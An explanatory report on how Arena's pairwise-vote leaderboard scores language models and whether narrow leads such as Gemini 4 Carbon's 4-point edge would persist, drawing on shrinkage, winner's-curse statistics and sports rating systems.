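# Do narrow pairwise-preference wins between language models persist on fresh evaluations?

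## How pairwise votes become scores, and what counts as a narrow lead

Pairwise preference evaluation ranks language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person, or sometimes another AI system, reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns many of these choices into a score for each language model, which determines its rank. The method suits requests that have no answer key, such as writing a wedding speech, because most people can still choose between two answers.

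The best-known table of this kind comes from Arena, a website where the public votes. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. The 18 November 2026 edition of its text board, which covers ordinary written chat, ranked 422 models using 9,191,536 votes. AI companies cite the rankings widely and a first place makes news, but the top models have very similar scores.

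On 16 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1526 points, and the older Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1522. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家, announced in its headline that Carbon had taken first place, but its text treated the two models as joint first because the 4-point gap was within the margin of error. We need to know what a 4-point gap means to judge whether Carbon would still lead if votes were collected again from other people, on other prompts or in another month.

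### From a vote to a score

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the site reveals their names after the visitor votes. The site then draws a new pair for the next prompt. Votes cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who set out the site's method in *Chatbot Arena*, add that an undecided visitor can keep chatting with both models, or press "tie" or "both are bad". They asked for comparisons instead of marks because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to mark answers by the same standard.

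Since July 2025, Arena has excluded votes on surplus copies of very common prompts from its ranking, which removes about a tenth of all votes. Since then it has also excluded conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity, for example by asking "What is your name?" (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

The remaining votes go into a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952 and ranks competitors who meet in pairs. Each competitor has one number, its strength, and only the difference between two strengths matters. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

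P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give a predicted win rate of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives the stronger model 73%. Arena's software fits all the models together, looking for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Carbon's lead over Argon can therefore come almost entirely from how each did against other models. The win rate calculated from their two scores is the formula's prediction rather than a tally of their battles with each other.

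The formula has no place for ties, which are common. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Arena gives each win or loss a weight of 2 and counts a tie as one win and one loss, each with a weight of 1. A tie is therefore worth half a win to each model. Suppose A and B have met 1,000 times, with 400 wins for A, 360 for B and 240 ties. A's share is (400 + 120) / 1,000, or 52.0%, which gives it a lead of about 14 Arena points. Without the ties, A has 400 wins out of 760, or 52.6%, and its lead grows to about 18 points.

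Arena also publishes the text board with ties left out, which shows this effect on the same real votes. Carbon's vote count falls from 4,273 to 3,309 and Argon's from 20,779 to 15,792, so nearly a quarter of their votes were ties. Their scores become 1550 and 1547, which narrows the lead from 4 points to 3. Lower down, an Anthropic model in eleventh place, one point behind a Google model and a Meta model, moves past both into ninth.

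For Arena, Chiang and colleagues deliberately collected more votes on pairs of models of similar strength, where the order was least certain. The fit gives each battle less weight the more often its pair meets, so that the choice of pairings does not bias the scores. Arena can also add terms to the formula, and it uses some for "style control", which adjusts for features of an answer such as length and formatting.

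The strengths themselves are small decimals: about 0.023 separates Carbon from Argon. Arena stretches them onto the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, on which a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. Huang and colleagues give the recipe as 400 times the strength, plus 1,000, plus a constant that pins one reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. (The multiplier 400 presupposes strengths in base-10 logarithms. For strengths in the formula above, which uses natural logarithms, it is 400/ln 10, or about 174.) The constants cancel when one score is subtracted from another, so 1526 means nothing by itself and only gaps carry information. For a gap of d points, the leader's expected win rate is

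1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead in Arena points | Leader's expected win rate | Outright wins in 1,000 battles, 240 of them ties |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | 386 to 374 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 394 to 366 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 409 to 351 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 520 to 240 |

The last column assumes roughly the share of ties that Carbon and Argon have, though a model with a 100-point lead would probably tie less often. For small gaps, seven points equal about one percentage point. Carbon's lead amounts to a dozen extra wins per thousand battles, and distinguishing that margin from an even split takes tens of thousands of votes.

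In this report, a narrow lead is one of less than about 20 Arena points, or a head-to-head win rate below about 53%. The cut-off is only a convention. On the 16 November board, every gap between neighbours in the first fifty places is narrow, the largest being the 11 points between second and third. The eighteen models from fourth place to twenty-first fit inside a single 20-point band.

### The margin of error and the rank spread

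Arena prints a margin beside each score, such as 1526 ± 10 for Carbon and 1522 ± 5 for Argon. These are 95% confidence intervals, which LMArena's public ranking code computes along with the scores. If one collected the votes many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score, meaning the value the estimate would approach as more votes of the same kind came in. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so Argon, with almost five times as many votes as Carbon, has a margin half as wide.

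The margin of error on a lead is wider than the margin on either model's score. The errors in the two scores are only roughly independent, because both scores come from one fit. If we treat them as independent, the margin on the lead is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. Carbon's lead is then 4 ± 11 points, so Carbon could be anywhere from 7 points behind to 15 ahead, which corresponds to a win rate between 49% and 52%.

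Alongside the scores Arena publishes a rank spread, the range of ranks that a model could hold given every model's confidence interval. LMArena defined it exactly when it introduced the measure:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower endpoint is above this model's upper endpoint.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper endpoint is above this model's lower endpoint.

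Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. Its best rank is 1 because no model has a lower endpoint above 1536. Its worst rank is 3 because only Argon, at 1527, and Meta's Muse Wonder, at 1517 (1511 ± 6), have upper endpoints above 1516. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is fourth at 1507 ± 6, so its interval ends at 1513. Arena therefore prints Carbon's spread as 1–3. Argon's spread is also 1–3 and Muse Wonder's is 1–8, which leaves three candidates for first place.

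A model's spread depends heavily on how many votes it has. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the OpenAI model just above it both score 1485, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3,995 votes and a spread of 9–50, while the OpenAI model has 43,925 votes and a spread of 13–34. Before LMArena adopted the spread, it published only the best possible rank. Under that system, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have appeared ninth and the OpenAI model thirteenth, because having fewer votes widens the spread and so improves the best possible rank. LMArena gave this advantage for new models as a reason for the change.

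LMArena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a loose criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rank spread of 3–10, which overlaps Carbon's at rank 3, so the two count as tied even though they are 19 points apart and their confidence intervals do not overlap. A tie under this rule is a reason to be cautious about the models' order, but it is not evidence that they are equally good.

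A more serious limit is that the intervals measure only sampling error among votes of one kind, from one crowd, over one period. The interval around Carbon's score does not account for the possibility that another crowd would have preferred Argon, or that Carbon happens to do well on the prompts that were popular that month. Collecting more votes from the same source would narrow the interval without addressing either possibility.

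### AI judges

Human votes come in slowly, so many developers instead use an AI judge, a language model that reads the prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Chiang and colleagues mention AlpacaEval and MT-Bench as tests that used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as the judge. In AlpacaEval, each tested model answers the same fixed list of instructions, the judge compares each answer with that of a single baseline model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Arena-Hard, from the group behind Arena, also compares each model with a baseline, but it uses demanding prompts written by Arena's visitors.

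The difference between two such scores is not a head-to-head win rate. If one model beats the baseline 60% of the time and another 58%, their odds against the baseline are 1.5 and 1.38, a ratio of 1.09. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that the first model would win 52.1% of direct comparisons with the second, a lead of about 14 Arena points. A two-percentage-point lead on this type of table is therefore also narrow.

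### What it means for a lead to persist

The question of whether Carbon's lead persists could be about its direction (is Carbon still ahead of Argon?), its size (is it still ahead by about 4 points?) or Carbon's rank (is it still first?). The answers can easily differ. New votes might put Carbon 1 point ahead of Argon and a third model ahead of both. Carbon's lead over Argon would then have kept its direction but lost about three quarters of its size, and Carbon would no longer be first. Here, a lead persists if it keeps the same direction, and the share of its size that remains is reported separately.

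Direction is the easiest of these to keep by luck. Two equally good models will come out in the same order half the time in a second set of votes, so a group of leads in which 60% keep their direction is only slightly better than chance. Rank is the easiest to lose because it depends on which other models are on the list. The model in ninth place on 16 November had 1497 points. A drop of 5 points, equivalent to 0.7 percentage points in its win rate, would have moved it to thirteenth if the other scores had not changed. A strong new release can also lower a model's rank without changing its score.

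A fresh evaluation compares the same models using votes that played no part in finding the lead. The board without ties is not fresh, because it recounts the votes that produced the lead. An evaluation can be fresh in its prompts, raters or date. New prompts show whether the lead depended on the original questions. New raters, who may be other visitors, paid experts or an AI judge, show whether it depended on the original raters' preferences.

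Votes collected on a later date also reflect any changes in the live site. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and on 12 May it started counting those votes. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, contain more coding, and follow on from an earlier conversation. A June score therefore reflects somewhat different work from a February score, even for an unchanged model. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy is to collect at least 1,000 votes on any model before adding it to the leaderboard. If a company first tested the model on the site under a code name before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived after the release.

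New votes on Arena usually involve new prompts, new raters and a new date. This makes them a demanding test, but if a lead disappears, one cannot tell which change was responsible. An experimenter who keeps the prompts and replaces only the judges can tell, but tests less. Later leaderboard snapshots are only partly fresh because Arena pools new votes with old ones. For example, Carbon's 7-point lead on Arena's board of 22 November 2026 still included the votes behind its original 4-point lead.

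## Why an observed lead is expected to shrink

Suppose Arena discarded its votes on Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon and collected the same number again from the same kind of visitor. Carbon's 4-point lead could grow or shrink, but it would more likely shrink, because part of any observed lead is luck, and the luck in the new votes would be independent of the luck in the old ones. How much it is likely to shrink depends on how noisy the scores are and how far apart such models usually are.

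### The shrinkage formula

Write the observed gap between two models as

d = g + e

Here g is the true gap, meaning the gap we would measure with unlimited votes of the same kind, and e is the sampling error. The error averages zero and has variance s² (the square of its standard deviation). The true gaps between pairs of comparable models also vary around zero, with variance t². Zero is the natural centre because the order in which we name the two models is arbitrary, and swapping them turns a gap of +3 into −3.

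Over many such pairs, the observed gaps have variance t² + s², because unrelated contributions add. Only the t² part reflects real differences. The best straight-line prediction of g from d has a slope equal to the covariance of g and d divided by the variance of d. That covariance is t², since d contains the whole of g plus an error that has nothing to do with it. Therefore

best estimate of g = d × t² / (t² + s²)

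The fraction is always below 1, so the estimate is always closer to zero than the observed gap. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage and the tendency behind it regression toward the mean. If g and e both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, the formula gives the exact average true gap among pairs with that observed gap, and the true gaps vary around this average with variance t²s²/(t² + s²). A repeat test has the same expected gap, because its new error also averages zero.

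### A 4-point lead worked through

On the 16 November board, Carbon's margin was ±10 and Argon's was ±5. Suppose first that Carbon had as many votes as Argon, so that both margins were ±5. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so each score would have a standard error of 2.55 and a variance of 6.5. If the two errors are independent, s², the variance of the difference between the scores, would be about 13.

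Now suppose the typical true gap, t, is 5 points, so about two thirds of comparable pairs have a true gap under 5 points. The fraction is then 25/(25 + 13), or 0.66, and the 4-point lead shrinks to an estimated 2.6 points.

The true gap still has a variance of 25 × 13/38, or 8.6, which gives a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The estimate of 2.6 lies 0.90 standard deviations above zero, so the chance that Carbon is truly better is about 82%. A repeat of the same size adds a fresh error with variance 13, so its observed lead has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The chance that the repeat also puts Carbon ahead is about 71%, and the chance that it shows a lead of 4 points or more is 38%.

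The 82% is the probability that Carbon is the better model, and the 71% is the probability that it leads in a repeat. In a much larger repeat, the probability that Carbon leads would be close to 82% but no higher, because there is an 18% chance that Argon is the better model, and a large test would show that.

The results depend on t, which nobody observes directly:

| Typical true gap (t) | Share of the lead that remains | Best estimate of a 4-point lead | Chance the leader is truly better | Chance an equal-sized repeat shows the same leader |
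|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 24% | 0.9 points | 70% | 59% |
| 5 points | 66% | 2.6 points | 82% | 71% |
| 15 points | 95% | 3.8 points | 86% | 77% |

The estimated size of the lead changes fourfold between the first and last rows. Its direction is less sensitive, and the chance that an equal-sized repeat agrees on the direction never exceeds 78%, however large t is. With Carbon's actual margin of ±10, s² rises to about 32.5. If the typical gap is 5 points, the estimated lead is then 1.7 points, with a 68% chance that Carbon is better and a 60% chance that a repeat agrees.

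The variance of the observed scores is the real variance plus the noise variance, so we can estimate t from the board by subtracting the noise. The eighteen models from fourth to twenty-first place lay within 20 points, which would give a variance of about 33 if their scores were evenly spaced. Subtracting 6.5 for noise, based on margins of ±5, leaves a real standard deviation of about 5 points for one model and 7 for the gap between two. With these estimates, the 4-point lead shrinks to 3.2 points, and the same model wins a repeat evaluation 75% of the time. This calculation is rough because the scores are not evenly spaced and some of these models have margins wider than ±5.

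Using all 422 models would give a t of at least many tens of points and almost no shrinkage. But most of those models are far weaker than the leaders, and the gap between a leader and an obsolete model is a poor guide to the gap between two leaders. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) discusses the choice of comparison group under the name "relevance".

Leaderboard software does not usually make this adjustment, even when its formula includes a similar term. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model with a small penalty on large strengths, which is equivalent to assuming in advance that strengths are normally distributed around zero. The penalty's weight of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1,200 Arena points, so it leaves a 4-point lead unchanged. Senn (2012) argues in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* that a vague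 assumption about one quantity is a very definite assumption about the whole collection it comes from. Here, the assumption implies that gaps of a thousand points are ordinary, but the gaps at the top of the board are much smaller.

### Scores from one fit share their errors

The worked example treats the errors in the two scores as independent, which is only roughly true. As Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, one battle affects the results of two models. If ρ is the correlation between the errors and both margins are ±5, then

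s² = 13 × (1 − ρ)

Battles between the two models make ρ positive. If Argon was lucky against other models, its score is too high, and each win Carbon had over Argon earns Carbon too much credit. Both scores rise, so the gap between them changes less than Argon's score does. If the other models' strengths are known exactly and every battle carries the same information, ρ equals the share of each model's battles that were between the two.

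If that share is a fifth, s² falls to 10.4, the estimated lead rises from 2.6 to 2.8 points, and the chance that a repeat agrees rises from 71% to 75%. A negative correlation of the same size would lower that chance to 69%. The correction is small compared with the effect of t. Readers can't make it from the margins printed beside the scores, because ρ depends on which models played each other.

### What choosing the leader adds

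The reasoning so far applies to any pair of models. In practice, people look at Carbon's score because it is the highest on the leaderboard, and the highest score is more likely than the others to have been inflated by luck.

If ten models are exactly equal and each score has a margin of ±5 points with independent errors, the top model will look about 3.9 points better than it is, on average. This is because the highest of ten draws from a normal curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, and the standard error here is 2.55 points. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a smaller example from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, in which the best-looking of three equal options appears 0.85 standard deviations too good. This effect is the winner's curse, which Smith and Winkler called the optimizer's curse.

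Each of the ten scores is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest one introduces bias. As Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) explain in *Inference on Winners*, an option is most likely to come first when its estimate happens to be too high. In the ten-model case, the leader's score exceeds its true value 99.9% of the time, since it falls short only if all ten errors are negative. The leader's 95% interval contains the true value only about 78% of the time.

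Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) show in *Inference for Losers* that estimates for highly ranked units are biased upward and those for low-ranked units downward. The runner-up among the ten equal models is therefore overrated too, and the leader beats it by only about 1.4 points on average. The winner's curse inflates the leader's score more than its lead over the second model, and it inflates the gap between the top and bottom of a board most of all.

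Real differences between models weaken the effect. If the typical gap between two of the ten models is 5 points, the leader's average inflation falls from 3.9 to 2.3 points, because some victories now reflect real strength. Simulations in Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* also show that the expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart.

More votes reduce the bias, but slowly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, define the bias at each rank as the expected difference between the observed and true scores of whichever model lands there. They prove that among tied models it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so four times as many votes would cut the 3.9 points to about 2. Their proof covers exact ties, which they use as a stand-in for models too close to separate. Andrews and colleagues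 argue that no sample is large enough to eliminate the bias for every set of competitors, since some true gaps could always be small compared with the remaining noise. The bias depends on the gaps between the best competitors relative to the margins of error, and at the top of Arena's leaderboard the gaps and margins are about the same size.

### Correcting the winner's interval

One response is to widen or move the leader's interval until it covers the true value at the stated rate, whatever the true strengths are. Andrews and colleagues give two ways to do this. Their conditional method uses the distribution of the leader's estimate across only those datasets in which this option wins, which is a normal curve cut off at the runner-up's estimate. If the runner-up is far behind, the cutoff removes almost nothing. If it is close, the interval can become extremely wide, because an estimate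 just above the cutoff barely limits how small the true value might be. Their hybrid method, which they recommend as the default, starts with a wide interval that allows for every option at once, then applies the conditional calculation inside it.

Zrnic and Fithian developed a third method, the zoom correction, which needs no assumption about how the scores depend on one another. It concentrates the allowance for error on the competitors close enough to win, so a clear leader gets nearly the ordinary confidence interval. They applied it to Chatbot Arena's votes from 2024, when a version of ChatGPT-4o was first. On Bradley–Terry scores, ChatGPT-4o was the only model that could truly be best. On raw win rates, six models could be, including a version of the much older GPT-3.5. Bradley–Terry scores adjust for the strength of opponents, and GPT-3.5 was probably among the six because it had faced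 weaker ones.

These methods protect against the worst case but provide little information about the typical one. They do not estimate how many narrow leads across a leaderboard will persist, because that requires some idea of how far apart the models usually are.

### Whether a Bayesian estimate needs the correction

The shrinkage formula is a Bayesian estimate. It updates a prior, which is a distribution of plausible true gaps, with the observed gap to get a posterior. Oddly, selection does not change the estimate. The posterior already uses all the data, so learning that Carbon came first adds nothing once every score is known. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this property of Bayesian estimates in 1994, and Senn (2008) examines it in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*.

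Senn's simulation shows how this fits with the winner's curse. He generated ten true values with variance 1, added errors with variance 4, and repeated this 1,000 times. In half the runs he picked one of the ten at random, and in the other half he picked the one with the highest observed value. The formula predicts that the true value is on average 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20, of the observed one. The simulated slope of true on observed values was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher observed values and so shrank more in absolute terms, but an observed value of 3 implied the same expected true value whether or not it was the highest of ten.

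The example of the ten equal models leads to the same conclusion. No model is truly better than another, so the right prior has t = 0. The formula then shrinks every score to the group's average, which removes the leader's 3.9 points of inflation. Subtracting a winner's-curse correction after shrinking the scores with the right prior would therefore correct for the same inflation twice.

This protection depends on how accurate the prior is. If an analyst assumes t = 15 for these ten models, the formula removes about 5% of the leader's excess, or 0.2 points, and leaves 3.7. With t = 5, it removes a third. Andrews and colleagues state that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average over true values drawn from the prior, but that this is not guaranteed if the true values come from a different distribution.

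Even a prior with the right overall spread can miss structure. Senn's second model groups drugs into chemical classes whose members resemble one another, as models from one company might. The estimate for a drug then depends on the number of other drugs in its class and their results. In his example, the best drug has an observed value of 3, the others average 1, and the simple prior gives an estimate of 2. With a hundred drugs, his formula gives anything from about 1 to about 2.2, depending on how much of the variation lies between classes. One set of results gives little information about which value is right. This model still needs no separate correction for selection, provided that the estimate uses all of the drugs' results and not only the winner's.

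An analyst can avoid guessing the prior by estimating it from many parallel cases, an approach known as empirical Bayes. Efron's version uses Tweedie's formula, which needs only m(x), the distribution of the observed values:

best estimate = x + s² × (slope of log m at x)

In the right tail, where observed values become rarer, the slope is negative and lowers the estimate. If m is a normal curve with variance t² + s², the slope is −x/(t² + s²), and the general formula reduces to the shrinkage formula above. Efron's later paper, *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014), applied the general formula to a comparison of gene activity in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without. The gene with the largest difference had an observed value of 5.29 standard errors, which the formula lowered to 4.09.

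Shrinkage is harder to estimate for leaderboards. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) notes that Efron's correction assumes independent estimates, but Bradley–Terry scores are not independent. The method also needs many cases near the value of interest, and only a few models are at the top of a leaderboard. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) warns that a curve fitted to the observed values may be one that no prior could have produced, in which case the result is not a Bayesian estimate.

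Shrinkage can work badly when the prior is chosen for convenience. Andrews and colleagues simulated choosing the best neighbourhoods for social mobility in 50 American commuting zones, using a normal prior estimated from the data. Shrinkage reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it, and the share of intervals that contained the true value ranged from 1% in one zone to over 80% in another. That share was lower on average where the normal curve fitted the neighbourhoods poorly. The percentages in the table above rely on the same kind of normal curve, so they are rough guides even if t is right. If most pairs of top models are nearly equal and a few are far apart, the formula shrinks a 4-point lead too little and a 15-point lead too much.

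### When the true gap itself moves

All of these calculations, like Arena's printed margins, cover only sampling error. New prompts or new raters can change g, the quantity the formula estimates, so a repeat can show a smaller lead even if sampling error did not inflate the first one.

An observed lead can also shrink because the true effect is smaller in the repeat, as in a case Andrews and colleagues describe. JOBSTART, an American experiment of the 1980s, tested job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. Only the San Jose site stood out, raising participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over the third and fourth years. When the government tried the San Jose model at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. The repeat sites really did have a smaller effect, perhaps because they lacked San Jose's close links with local employers. Simulations based on the original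 13 sites showed that selection could have inflated the best result by nearly $2,000, but San Jose was so far ahead that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by $3 at most.

The formula can account for such changes if their rough size is known. Suppose the true gap in the new setting differs from the old one by a random amount with variance h². The expected lead in the worked example is still 2.6 points, but the uncertainty around it grows. If h is 5 points, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that an equal-sized repeat shows the same leader falls from 71% to 65%. Unlimited votes in the new setting would raise it only to 68%, compared with 82% if the true gap had not changed.

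Allowing for both effects has improved forecasts elsewhere. In *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, Pawel and Held (2020) used data from four projects that had repeated published experiments. A model that allowed for inflated first results and for real differences between the original and repeat experiments predicted the repeat results well in two projects. In the other two, it still did substantially better than a forecast that used the original results without adjustment.

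Assuming a random change that averages zero also favors the leader. If a company tuned its model to the tastes of Arena's visitors, switching to a different group of raters would tend to reduce the lead, so the expected result would be below 2.6 points.

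## What sports ratings show about narrow margins

Sports competitors keep playing after the first standings appear, so anyone can compare an early lead with later results. Baseball records go back more than a century, and online Go servers hold millions of dated games. Statisticians have used these records to measure how much of a small lead persists, and designers of rating systems have built the findings into their formulas.

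### Eighteen batters after 45 at-bats

A baseball player's batting average is hits divided by at-bats, or official turns at the plate. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used the averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages over the remainder, which ranged from 70 to 586 at-bats per player. One set of predictions repeated the early averages. The other pulled each player's average toward the group average of .265, keeping about 21% of the original distance. Efron and Morris calculated that fraction from the spread of the early averages alone, much as the shrinkage formula does with t and s.

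| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Frank Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Jay Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Max Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, in units of the sampling variance of one early average. The shrunken predictions had a total squared error of 5.01 and were closer for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions. Efron and Morris included him deliberately, because his earlier seasons showed he was an unusually good hitter and they wanted to try the method on an extreme case. When they capped how far any one prediction could move, his rose to .334 and the total error fell to about 4.5.

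Efron and Morris did not report how often the early leader in a pair stayed ahead, but readers can count this from their table. Of the 153 possible pairs of players, 141 had different early averages, and in 84 of these (60%) the player who was ahead early also did better over the rest of the season. The leader stayed ahead in 13 of the 27 pairs separated by a single hit, about what chance would give, and in 33 of the 50 pairs at least five hits apart. All these pairs come from the same 18 players, so the percentages are rough.

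Shrinking every player's rating by the same fraction cannot change their order, but noisier estimates shrink more, and that can. Efron and Morris found this with infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities of El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate also had the largest standard error, and it dropped to twelfth after shrinkage. A newly listed model with few votes also has a noisy score. Suppose that the true scores of the leading models on Arena's 16 November board centre on 1500 with a standard deviation of 10 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's 1526 ± 10 then shrinks to 1520.6 and Gemini 4 Argon's 1522 ± 5 shrinks to 1520.7, so Carbon's lead disappears. The earlier calculation kept part of the lead because it used only the gap between the two models and ignored how far both were above the rest.

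### Records in one-run games

A one-run game is the closest possible win in baseball. Fans often credit a team that wins many of these games with nerve. If they are right, the same team should keep winning them.

Tom Ruane's *Looking for Clutch Performance in One-Run Games*, published by Baseball Think Factory, examined team records from 1901 to 1997. Good teams win a smaller share of their one-run games than of their other games (.600 against .674 for the best group), and bad teams win a larger share (.400 against .316 for the worst). Ruane therefore subtracted the typical difference for teams with similar overall records, which left a measure of how far each team exceeded or fell short of expectations in close games.

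This measure differed by .1003 on average across 1,838 pairs of consecutive seasons, and by .1034 when Ruane compared each season with that of a randomly chosen team and year. A team's close-game record was therefore only slightly closer to its own record a year later than to a random team's. Overall winning percentage differed by .0594 between consecutive seasons and .0952 between random ones. If the values follow normal curves, these averages imply a year-to-year correlation of about 0.6 for overall records and 0.06 for the close-game measure.

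Later work supports this. Mains paired every team's one-run record since 1969 with its one-run record the following season (*Rangers’ one-run record*) and concluded that the two have little or no correlation (*One-run games and in-season variance*). The one-run record did not predict the next season's overall record either. Halfway through the 2019 season, the New York Yankees had the best one-run record in the major leagues, with 13 wins and 5 losses. A fair coin gives 13 or more heads in 18 tosses about 5% of the time, so we should expect one or two of the 30 teams to do that well by luck alone.

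The best group of teams won 60% of their close games and the worst group won 40%, so close games carry some information about strength. But when a team wins more close games than its other results predict, the surplus does not last. The nearest equivalent on a leaderboard is a model with an unexpectedly good record against one close rival. That record is weaker evidence than the model's results against the whole field.

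### How much of a result is chance

Sports differ in how often the weaker side wins. In *How often does the best team win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) compared the four major North American leagues, the NBA (basketball), NFL (American football), NHL (ice hockey) and MLB (baseball), mostly over the 2006 to 2016 seasons. Win-loss records are a poor basis for comparing leagues because an NFL team played 16 regular-season games and an MLB team 162. Lopez and colleagues instead converted bookmakers' odds into win probabilities, after checking that teams won about as often as the odds implied. They used these probabilities to estimate each team's strength week by week, then drew pairs of teams at random and calculated the stronger team's chance of winning on neutral ground.

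*Randomness in Competitions* (2012) studies the same leagues over a whole season and estimates the chance that the strongest team finishes with the best record, given the number of games and how often upsets happen.

| League | Games per team | Median chance that the better team wins | Equivalent lead in Arena points | Chance that the best team has the best record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 82 | 67% | 123 | 45% |
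| NFL | 16 | 64% | 100 | 30% |
| NHL | 82 | 57% | 49 | 32% |
| MLB | 162 | 56% | 42 | 31% |

Even in baseball, where teams are closest in strength, the typical gap between two teams is about ten times Carbon's lead over Argon and twice the 20-point limit for a narrow lead. Single baseball games are still very hard to forecast. When Lopez and colleagues forecast games from their strength estimates, the mean squared error was 0.245 for baseball and 0.194 for basketball. Calling every game 50–50 would have scored 0.25.

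An MLB team plays ten times as many games as an NFL team, but the strongest MLB team is no more likely to finish first than the strongest NFL team, because each baseball game is closer to 50-50. Whether a large number of results is enough to rank competitors reliably depends on how much they differ in strength.

*Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, published by the Society for American Baseball Research, estimates that differences in skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of team records after about 81 games. The Hardball Times' *Elo vs. Regression to the Mean* puts the figure at about 70 and forecasts a team's winning percentage by adding 70 games of average performance, 35 wins and 35 losses, to its actual record. A team that starts with 15 wins in 25 games has a winning percentage of .600 but a forecast of .526. If it reaches 60 wins in 100 games, its winning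 percentage is still .600 but its forecast rises to .559.

### How rating systems allow for luck

Arpad Elo, a physicist, designed his rating system for chess. After each game,

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the expected result comes from the same 400-point curve that Arena uses. The constant K limits how far one game can move a rating. FiveThirtyEight, an American data-journalism site, set K at 20 for the NFL, according to Paine's *NFL Elo Ratings Are Back!*, which reprints Nate Silver's original description of the system. Before an adjustment for the winning margin, a team that beats an equal opponent gains 10 points. A team rated 100 points above its opponent gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat. The site used a K of 4 for baseball, which has many games.

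Updating a rating in small steps limits the effect of a lucky week, but it does not shrink the rating by the right amount. The Hardball Times simulated 10,000 baseball teams, each with a constant strength, over 1,000 games. After 162 games, Elo underestimated the teams it rated above average, forecasting a winning percentage of .535 when their true one was .540. After 1,000 games, it overestimated them, forecasting .553 when the true figure was .543. With K, which controls the step size, set to 4, Elo never becomes more precise than a properly shrunken average of 278 games, because each new result reduces the weight of the old ones.

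Between seasons, FiveThirtyEight also moved every team's rating one third of the way back to the average. If two teams finished at 1800 and 1740 and the average was 1500, they started the next season at 1700 and 1660, and the 60-point lead became 40. The adjustment shrinks a lead but doesn't change which team is ahead. Lopez and colleagues later used their betting data to estimate how far teams actually moved toward the average between seasons. The estimate was 31% for the NFL (close to FiveThirtyEight's third), 38% for the NBA and MLB, and 46% for the NHL.

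The resulting forecasts were useful but less accurate than the bookmakers'. In Silver's test on past games, the ratings picked the right side of the point spread, the margin by which bookmakers expect the favourite to win, 51% of the time. Before the 2015 season, the two highest-rated teams had only a 15% and a 14% chance of winning the championship.

Mark Glickman's Glicko system, from the 1990s, adds a rating deviation to each rating to measure how uncertain it is. A result changes a rating more when that rating is uncertain, and less when the opponent's rating is uncertain. *Glicko-Boost* illustrates a later version with an invented tournament in which two players of similar rating both score half a point. The player with a deviation of 70 falls from 2265 to 2211, and the player with a deviation of 200 falls from 2255 to 2082. The deviation shrinks as a player completes more games and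 grows as time passes, since the player's strength may have changed. Arena's margin of error does not account for the age of the votes in this way.

### Forecasts of later games

Whether any of these refinements helps is a question one can settle by forecasting games that the ratings have not used. Coulom, in *Whole-History Rating*, tuned several systems on 726,648 games from an online Go server, then measured how often each picked the winner in 2.3 million later games:

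| System | Winner predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Elo | 55.12% |
| Glicko | 55.52% |
| Bradley–Terry with fixed strengths | 55.67% |
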